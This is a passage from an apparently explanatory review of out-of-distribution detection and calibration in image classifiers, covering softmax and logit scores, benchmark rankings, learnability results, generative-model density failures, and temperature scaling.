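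Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it for objects from the ImageNet classes. They also added synthetic images as "unit tests", named after the small checks that any working program should pass. They suggested that a detector fails such a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

### Larger label sets and the maximum logit

The move to ImageNet also exposed a weakness of the MSP that had not been apparent on small datasets. In 2019, Hendrycks and others proposed using the largest logit as the score, without the softmax. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the two scores often do about equally well on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but the maximum logit can be substantially better on datasets with as many classes as ImageNet.

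This can happen because ImageNet has many classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 12 for each of two breeds and 0 for the other 998 classes. The two breeds split the probability, so the MSP is just under 50%. An unfamiliar image with a single logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0 gets an MSP of 75%. The unfamiliar image therefore looks more normal than the dog by MSP, but less normal by maximum logit, which is 8 for the unfamiliar image and 12 for the dog.

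The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be low for a dog because the classifier splits probability between two known breeds, which doesn't indicate that the dog is novel. The maximum logit also reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

ODIN's high temperature gives it part of the same advantage. At a large T, the score depends on the mean gap between the top logit and the others, which is about 12 for the dog and 8 for the unfamiliar image. If the other logits have about the same average for every image, ODIN without its input change ranks images in almost the same order as the maximum logit, which doesn't require choosing a temperature.

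The MSP can detect outliers well even when the images are large photographs. In experiments by Tack and colleagues, the MSP of a classifier for 30 ImageNet classes had AUROCs between 80% and 97% on eight sets of outliers, averaging 90%. The AUROC was lowest for photographs of food and highest for dogs. This fits the earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, in which variety made the task harder though the images were the same size.

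### Rankings that change with the datasets

By 2021, the inventors of each new detector had claimed that it beat the previous ones on datasets they had selected. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on the same 16 pairs of normal and outlier datasets. The Mahalanobis detector, from 2018, measures how far an image's internal features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread of those features. None of the three was inherently better than the others, and the best one depended on the pair of datasets.

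An example with two classes of points in a plane shows why no ranking of detectors need hold for every kind of outlier. The classes are round clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred 1.5 units to the left and right of the origin. A point 10 units to the right of the origin is 8.5 standard deviations from the nearest centre, so a distance detector flags it, but the MSP misses it because the classifier is almost 100% confident. A point at the origin is only 1.5 standard deviations from both centres, so the distance detector misses it, but the MSP flags it because the classifier's confidence is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes.

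Tajwar and colleagues also used toy datasets to explain the inconsistencies. They found that a method's advantage on one pair of datasets may disappear when training data is scarce, partly because the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate how all the features vary together. They suggested that OOD detection may be too broad a problem, and that researchers should look for more specific structure to exploit.

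OpenOOD, a shared test platform, fixes the choice of datasets in advance. It separates near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For a classifier with 200 ImageNet classes, NINCO is one of the two near-OOD sets. The platform also sets aside separate outliers for validation, so researchers can tune a detector without using the test outliers.

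*OpenOOD v1.5* tested nearly 40 methods and combinations of methods on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the OpenOOD results showed that the best detector differs from one benchmark to another. They also cite a later study by Krumpl and others, which tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best for all 56 versions.

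ODIN therefore did not reliably outperform the MSP. It led on larger photographs in OD-test, where it had example outliers for tuning, but it had no consistent advantage across the 16 pairs. Without outliers for tuning, it sometimes did worse than the MSP in Hsu and colleagues' tests. An engineer with no sample of the expected outliers has little reason to prefer ODIN, which also takes more computation.

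### Scoring every kind of failure together

A detector that separates datasets well may still prevent few wrong answers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues (2022) objected that four separate fields were studying how to detect classifier failures, each with its own measures and baselines. OOD researchers usually tested detectors only on new classes. But a classifier can also fail on ordinary test images, and on familiar classes photographed in poor lighting or with an unusual camera. Jaeger and colleagues argued that for most applications it is unrealistic to assume that only new classes cause failures.

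Suppose a system receives 1,000 images. Fifty show unknown classes, and the classifier mislabels another 100 that show known classes. Detector A flags 45 of the unknown images and 40 of the mislabeled ones, so 65 wrong answers get through. Detector B flags 35 of the unknown images and 70 of the mislabeled ones, so 45 get through. If both raise the same number of false alarms, B makes the system safer, although A would score higher on a test of OOD detection.

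*OpenOOD v1.5* also has a "full-spectrum" setting that addresses part of this objection. It adds images of familiar classes with a changed appearance and requires the detector to accept them. This still differs from failure detection. If the classifier takes a blurred photograph of a dog for a cat, the detector should accept the image in the full-spectrum setting, because dogs are a known class, but flag it under failure detection, because the answer is wrong.

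One suitable measure for failure detection is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The system answers inputs one at a time, starting with those it is most confident about, and the AURC is the average of the selective risk, the error rate on the inputs answered so far, after each answer. For example, if the system answers four inputs and gets only the third wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. A lower value is better, and an image from an unknown class always counts as an error.

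When all kinds of failure counted, the MSP's successors lost much of their advantage. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that simple baselines often remained competitive in this benchmark. They cite a similar result from medical imaging, where no score beat the MSP across all sources of failure. On another medical benchmark, devoted to OOD detection, scores based on a network's internal features did best. The MSP's strength is responding to difficulty, which doesn't improve its results on most tests of OOD detection.

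### Matching the score to the network

In November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether the changes in ranking follow a pattern. They trained networks on four image datasets, with three training methods and two main architectures, the convolutional network VGG-13 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to measure how close each outlier dataset was to the training data, and grouped the outlier datasets into near, middle and far. The groups depend on the training data, so SVHN, for example, was in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR but in the far group for networks trained on TinyImageNet.

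Statistical tests identified all the scores that were indistinguishable from the best one. For detecting misclassified images, simple scores computed from the probabilities, the family that includes the MSP, dominated on both architectures.

For outliers, the results depended on the network and the distance:

| Task | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | Scores from the probabilities | Scores from the probabilities |
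| Near outliers | Scores from the margin between classes | Mainly scores from reconstruction errors and residuals |
| Far outliers | Scores from feature geometry become more competitive | Mainly scores from reconstruction errors and residuals |

Feature-geometry scores use where an image's features lie relative to the training classes or the boundaries between them. Residual scores measure the part of the features that lies outside the directions common in the training data. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is still a strong choice for catching a classifier's own errors, but other kinds of score do better on new classes and on images from distant sources.

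Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier linked these changes to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to bunch tightly around one point per class late in training. Scores that use class averages or boundaries did better when the features had collapsed further. They used eight measurements of collapse, and no outliers, to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18. On average, the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best available one by 55% to 80% less than the strongest single detector did.

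This comparison favours the shortlist because it uses only the result of the shortlist's best member. An engineer still has to pick one member, and without outliers has no direct way to know which is best.

### Other training objectives

The MSP was designed for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, so another way to improve detection would be to replace the loss. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three alternatives in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They used ResNet-18 for all four and followed OpenOOD's rules.

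Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together in the network's feature space and pushes images of different classes apart. Prototype loss pulls each image towards a learned centre for its class. Average-precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all others. Each network used a score suited to its training. Networks trained with cross-entropy used either the MSP or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Those trained with triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image.

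Across five training runs for each combination, cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC overall on near and far outliers from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, though the alternatives were competitive in some cases. Prototype and average-precision loss matched cross-entropy's classification accuracy. These results give no reason to abandon cross-entropy training for the sake of detection.

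The experiment compared pairs of losses and scores, so one of the alternatives might have done better with a different score. It did not include ODIN or other detectors added after training, and Genç and colleagues did not report FPR95. The results therefore support using the MSP or entropy with an ordinary classifier as a sensible default, but they don't show that either is the best score for such a classifier.

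### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

All of these benchmarks use training sets with visually varied classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and lorries, but many systems in use are trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides from one type of microscope. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested eight such datasets, including satellite pictures, rocks, food and yoga poses. Even under extreme shifts, FPR95 could exceed 50%, so a detector might accept most images from a different domain.

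They attribute this to training, which does not require the classifier to learn features that all its classes share. Tissue slides have a common general appearance, so that appearance doesn't help tell their classes apart. Training with cross-entropy keeps the feature directions that separate the classes and suppresses the rest, including those that would distinguish a slide from a street scene. The last layer computes its logits mostly from the remaining directions, so a street scene that happens to resemble a slide along them gets similar logits and a similar MSP.

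They express this as an upper limit on how different the MSP scores of the two groups can be:

difference in scores ≤ ‖W‖ · ε + 2 · η · τ

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the last layer can magnify a change in the features, and ε is the difference between normal and unfamiliar images along the class directions. The number η measures how strongly the last layer responds to all other directions, and τ measures how much of the features lies in those directions. When ε, η and τ are all small, the MSP can hardly separate normal from unfamiliar images at any threshold. Yang and colleagues present the formula as a diagnosis, since the true difference may be far below the limit it gives.

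They checked the explanation by counting the directions in which the features vary noticeably. For six of the eight datasets, this count was close to the number of classes, although ResNet-50 features have 2,048 dimensions. Features for the rock and rubbish datasets, whose classes are more varied internally, varied in many more directions, as the explanation implies. Unfamiliar images still usually had slightly larger features outside the class directions, so training had weakened the signal without removing it.

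This seems to conflict with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's finding that some scores do better as features collapse, but they compared detectors with one another on varied datasets such as CIFAR, where the features that separate aeroplanes from frogs can also help to recognise a foreign image. A single-domain dataset lacks those features, and choosing another score for the same network helps much less.

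Yang and colleagues instead changed the training. They also trained their classifier to predict some of the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels on many kinds of image, after removing the part that separates the classes. With ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points for three feature-based detectors: the Mahalanobis detector, a nearest-neighbour detector and ViM, which combines logits with residuals.

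A detector using DINOv2 features alone wrongly accepted 81.2% of images from unseen classes within the same domain, but only 1.1% of images from other domains.

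## Whether a classifier's confidence can reveal an unfamiliar input

The early detectors may have given uneven results only because nobody had found the right score yet. Several researchers have argued instead that a classifier trained only on familiar inputs lacks the information a detector needs. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and some apply to photographs much better than others.

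### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network classify it with almost total confidence. Most image classifiers of the time were ReLU networks, whose activation function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

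A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the logit of every class k is a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights v in any region. Then for almost every x, the probability that the network gives one of the classes on the input αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows.

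To prove this, Hein and colleagues followed the input along a straight line away from the origin as α increases. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

α · (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

As α increases, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest vₖ · x and every other logit grows without limit. If two classes have logits of 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, the gap is 1 at α = 10, which gives a confidence of 73%, and 5 at α = 30, which gives 99.3%. The theorem holds for "almost every" x because two classes can tie in a few directions.

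A higher temperature divides the gap between the logits by a constant, so the network still becomes highly confident, only farther from the training data. ODIN's input change raises the confidence further. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem. They pointed to radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all the logits are close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

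The theorem, like Vernekar and colleagues' argument about distant points, does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are limited. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they forced the resulting images back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Valid images can therefore trigger the effect, but these images are unusual because, at a factor of 8, about seven-eighths of the pixel values end up at the maximum.

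The networks were less extreme on real photographs. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 74% to 80% on four unfamiliar datasets, with AUROCs of 85% to 87%.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be uncertain about noise images and about the most confidently classified variant they could find near each one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting these variants rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, and for house numbers it rose from 85% to 98%, but for CIFAR-100 photographs it stayed at about 85%. Overconfidence on photographs that resemble the training set is thus largely a separate problem from overconfidence far from the data, and the theorem explains only overconfidence far from the data.

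*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that softmax confidence scores 75% to 99% on OOD detection across datasets and architectures, and gives a reason why it works this well. A deep network extracts the features useful for its training task and filters out much of the rest, which tends to make it less certain about unfamiliar images. In a plane with two or three classes, by contrast, unfamiliar points often fall in regions where the network is confident.

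### Uncertainty about the label

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from the same filtering but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that training gives a network no reason to learn features that don't separate its classes, which generalizes the point Yang and colleagues made about single-domain classifiers. An unfamiliar image that shares the learned features with a known class will get a high confidence, however different it looks to a person.

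A score computed from the classifier's probabilities measures how unsure it is about which known label applies, while one computed from its features measures how unusual those features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues looked for cases where these quantities disagree.

An ordinary image can also have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) if it is ambiguous. This can happen when a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a computer mouse, which are separate ImageNet classes, or when a dog could belong to either of two similar breeds. Li and colleagues took ImageNet pictures to which human annotators had given several labels and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside the 1,000 classes. The AUROC for telling the two sets apart was only about 60%. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty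 in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) likewise limits its favourable results for softmax confidence to datasets whose labels are not very ambiguous.

The opposite case is a clear picture of something unknown. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many obvious dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks. Using a network's features instead of its confidence worked no better in a similar test. A ResNet-18 learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%.

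Networks with two or three classes need few detailed features, so these demonstrations are favourable cases for the argument. The problem shrinks slowly as networks get larger. Across 14 classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and three sets of outliers, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The largest network, pretrained on images from across the internet, still accepted between 45% and 56% of the outliers.

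Li and colleagues tested whether the features lacked the necessary information or the detectors failed to use it. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, an advantage no real detector has. They called the classifier's remaining error irreducible, and on ImageNet-OOD it was over 5% even for the largest network. The ordinary detectors did considerably worse. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most helpful directions in the features closed much of the gap, raising its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened its performance on textures and wildlife photographs.

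A large network often has useful information about an outlier, but an engineer doesn't know in advance which part to use. "Irreducible" is a strong word for the error of one linear classifier on one set of features, since a different training method can produce different features.

Li and colleagues extended the objection to several proposed remedies. They added an outlier class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights does not help in principle either, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs are no less likely to appear.

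A detector can also score badly because the benchmark is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports on a benchmark whose "outliers" included a class the network had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents the flaw as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, which also applies to clean benchmarks.

### Modelling the inputs themselves

The obvious alternative is to model the inputs themselves, p(x), so that unfamiliar ones get a low density. Bishop suggested this in 1994, and Nguyen's group later hoped for such a model. By 2018, generative models could produce convincing small photographs, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether they also gave unfamiliar inputs a low density, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

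Their main model was Glow, which computes the density of an image exactly. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

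The same error occurred in two other types of generative model and in an average of five Glow models. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers. The failure of PixelCNN++ in the earlier tests was therefore part of a wider pattern.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to contrast. For a simplified version of Glow, and two datasets with about the same average image, they derived an approximation of the form

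average log p(new) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ · Σ hᵢ · (new varianceᵢ − training varianceᵢ)

Here i runs over the pixel values, and hᵢ is the curvature of log p, which is negative for the usual choices of model. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images in all three colour channels, so both factors are negative and the house numbers are more likely under the model. As the formula implies, fading any photograph towards grey raised its density. Images of a single colour had the highest density.

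They did not conclude that generative models are useless for detection, since other scores and training methods had given better results. Li and colleagues make a more general objection, which would hold even for a perfect model of p(x). By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is an outlier depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact model of the normal inputs gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it treats −2 as being as suspicious as 2. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, simply ranks smaller numbers as more normal and reaches 92%. Nobody could choose that model without knowing where the outliers would be.

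Some researchers have therefore proposed testing whether an input is typical rather than whether its density is high. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in an image is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The all-zero image has the highest density, but almost every image drawn this way lies about 55 units from it. A test based on distance from zero would therefore flag the all-zero image, but a test based on the average pixel value would not. The choice of test again depends on which differences matter, and p(x) doesn't determine that.

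### What can be learned without outliers

Li and colleagues criticise particular methods. Another line of work asks whether any method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference, used the standard theory of learnability. A method A receives n labelled examples S, all of them normal, and produces a rule that labels normal inputs and flags outliers. Detection is learnable if

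E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) falling to zero as n grows

R is the average loss on a mixture of normal inputs and outliers, and inf R(h) is the lowest loss of any rule h the method could have chosen. The same ε(n) has to work for every mixture under consideration.

If outliers can make up any share of inputs, no method can always learn the best rule for rejecting them. The problem is inputs that could be either normal or outliers. Suppose one kind of input makes up 20% of normal inputs and 60% of outliers. If a tenth of all inputs are outliers, accepting this kind is better, because 18% of all inputs are normal ones of this kind and only 6% are outliers of this kind. If half are outliers, the figures are 10% and 30%, so rejecting this kind is better. The training examples are the same in both cases, so a method can't use them to determine which rule is better.

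The AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers, so this example doesn't affect it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) nevertheless proved a similar impossibility result for the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The bell curves illustrate why, since the best ranking reverses if the outliers are centred on −2 instead of 2, and the normal examples don't indicate which ranking to use.

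Fang and colleagues showed that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection rules based on ordinary neural networks are learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, so a guarantee that assumes unlimited training data means little in practice.

The more useful positive result is that far-OOD detection is learnable with a suitable set of rules if the inputs are bounded and outliers always keep a minimum distance from normal inputs. A nearest-neighbour detector is then enough, provided the known classes are learnable. Fang and colleagues classed handwritten digits as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may overlap, and they left open whether near-OOD detection is feasible. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, which agrees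 with the benchmark results.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. The usual definition of learnability requires one number of examples that is enough in every case. They let the number vary from case to case, and several of the negative results became positive. With this weaker guarantee, an engineer may not know in advance how much data is enough.

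### Catching errors without identifying the source

In practice, a system may only need to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, as Kamath and colleagues argued in their objection to outlier detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested the MSP on this task as well as one other, and simple confidence scores performed well in Jaeger and colleagues' wider tests of failure detection.

This reply answers the objection about ambiguous images. If a classifier gives similar probabilities to keyboard and mouse, a low score is a sensible warning even though the photograph is ordinary. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same overlap in classifiers trained with some incorrect labels. These classifiers mostly have low confidence on the familiar images they get wrong, and those images receive scores like those of outliers. A novelty detector confuses the two groups, but a system that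 sends doubtful cases to a person should flag both.

The reply also applies to unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles correctly. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MSP accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and did no better than a random score. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting a pair does harm only if the model's answer is wrong. Li and colleagues say that many users would rather have a model that copes with images from a new hospital than one that flags them all. In their tests, Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10 percentage points.

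By contrast, when a vehicle classifier confidently labels a dog as a truck, the label is wrong and the high score hides the error, so the detector fails at both tasks. The same is true of the scaled inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem whenever they belong to no known class, although a simple check on the range of the input would catch many of those.

The impossibility results also still hold in part. A method such as SGR can limit errors on inputs from the same source as its labelled examples, but we can't tell from those examples how confident the classifier will be about classes nobody has collected.

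## The finding that modern networks were overconfident

Researchers can check a classifier's confidence on familiar classes against labelled examples. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks predicted well-calibrated probabilities, as did bagged trees, which average many decision trees. Naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method, pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In a conference abstract with the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) wrote that the comparison covered seven learning algorithms and seven problems, with 2,000 models for each problem.

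In June 2017, the month ODIN appeared, Guo, Pleiss and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks, unlike earlier ones, were poorly calibrated. They presented the paper at ICML in Sydney that year. They trained a 5-layer LeNet (a 1998 design) and a 110-layer ResNet (a 2016 design) on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to that. The ResNet classified 72% correctly, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

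The 2005 finding came from two-class problems, so it is a weak basis for comparison with a network that chooses among 100 classes. The LeNet result is better evidence of a change, because both networks used the same training images and test set.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

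Researchers can't measure calibration exactly on a finite test set, because few predictions share the same confidence. They therefore sort the predictions into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a handful of images.

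The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In this formula, N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins and considered only the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Seventy have a confidence of 95%, and 80% of those are right. The other 30 have a confidence of 65%, and 60% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5, or 12%. An engineer who accepted only the predictions at 95% would expect 5% of them to be wrong, but 20% would be.

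In this example, confidence is too high in both bins, so the ECE is the average confidence of 86% minus the accuracy of 74%. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of a classifier that is overconfident in every bin can't exceed its error rate, which is low for a very accurate classifier.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by varying one feature at a time. They made a ResNet with 64 filters per layer deeper, then made a 14-layer ResNet wider. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, even where the extra capacity reduced classification error. The smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated.

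"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also reported tests of batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training and makes very deep networks practical. Batch normalisation slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration, whether the learning rate was high or low.

Designers had come to use less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much as those of earlier years. In a 110-layer ResNet, adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore tends to make calibration worse than it needs to be.

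Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, and they left the reason for these effects to future work. Each experiment used one type of network. The ECE changed with these features, but the results don't show how much of the difference between LeNet and the ResNet came from each one.

### How training raises confidence after the errors are gone

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" proposed an explanation based on the log loss, −log P(y|x), also called the cross-entropy. A large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, but training can still lower its loss by making the correct predictions more confident.

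A network can reduce its loss on a correctly classified image by multiplying all the logits by the same factor greater than 1. The earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%, and doubling them raises it to 99.7%. If the top class is correct, the loss falls from 0.07 to 0.003, although the network has learned nothing new about the image.

On new images, some predictions are wrong, and the same change makes those errors more expensive. Consider a two-class classifier that gets every training image right but only 90% of test images, with the same confidence on all of them:

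| Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 90% |

Raising the confidence to 99% improves the training loss and worsens the test loss, while accuracy stays the same.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 passes through the data. Test error and test loss both dropped at once. For the rest of training, the network overfitted to the log loss, which got worse on test images, but the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The researchers concluded that the gain in accuracy came with worse probabilities. Stopping training at the lowest test loss would have produced a better-calibrated network that made more mistakes.

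Later theory complicates the explanation based on network size. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer model with random first-layer weights, which is simple enough to solve exactly. They found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but with well-chosen regularization the calibration error did not rise steadily with the number of parameters. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites other theoretical work which found that even simple regression models with fewer parameters than training examples can be overconfident, so overconfidence does not require an excess of parameters.

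### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared several ways to correct a trained network's confidence. Temperature scaling, the simplest, divides all logits by a temperature T, as ODIN does. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images held out from training. Dividing by T does not change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same.

In the two-class example, a confidence of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two logits, and 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 2.1 therefore reduces the confidence from 99% to 90%, which lowers the test loss from 0.47 back to 0.33. Finding the temperature takes a fraction of a second, and because it is the only number to fit, there is little opportunity to overfit again.

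Fitted temperatures are typically small. In 2023 tests by Clarté and colleagues, the temperatures for eight image classifiers were between 1.07 and 2.14, far below ODIN's usual 1000.

Temperature scaling is a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, an older correction for two-class problems that multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. Matrix scaling, a fuller generalisation of Platt scaling, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights with a row and a column for each class and b is a list with one number per class. The table gives some of the results in percent.

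| Data | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 26.5 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 21.9 |
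| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | did not converge |
| News texts, 20 categories | Averaging network | 20.1 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 9.1 |

For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while matrix scaling raised it to 25.5%. Matrix scaling has to fit 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and only 5,000 images were available for fitting them. It also changed many predictions, which raised the test error from 27.8% to 38.8%.

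Histogram binning, another standard correction, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of predictions of similar confidence in the labelled sample. It lowered the same network's ECE to 2.7%. But it works on each class separately and can change which class has the highest confidence, so the error rose to 34.8%. On ImageNet, it raised the ResNet-152's error from 22% to 48%.

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations of image dataset and network, and in most of the others it was close to the lowest. Guo and colleagues wrote that it outperformed all the other methods on images, though their results are slightly more mixed. On text it did about as well as the other methods. It failed to reduce the ECE only on a set of Reuters news stories, where the ECE was already below 1%.

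Vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, produced nearly the same multiplier for every class, so the networks' confidence was too high by roughly the same factor across all classes. Clarté and colleagues found further support for this by choosing the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy, instead of the one that minimizes the log loss. The two methods gave almost the same temperatures and calibration errors. For one ResNet on CIFAR-100, the temperatures were 1.73 and 1.79, and the ECE fell from 14% to 2.6% and 2.2%.

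The correction assumes that the labelled images come from the same distribution as the images the network is later used on. Researchers later examined this assumption by testing confidence when the distribution shifts.

### Differences between old and new networks

The claim that calibration had deteriorated depends heavily on CIFAR-100, where LeNet had an ECE of 4.9% and the newer networks had 10.4% to 16.5%. On CIFAR-10, LeNet had 3.0% and the newer networks had 3.3% to 4.6%, a difference that users would hardly notice. Guo and colleagues did not report LeNet's calibration on any other dataset.

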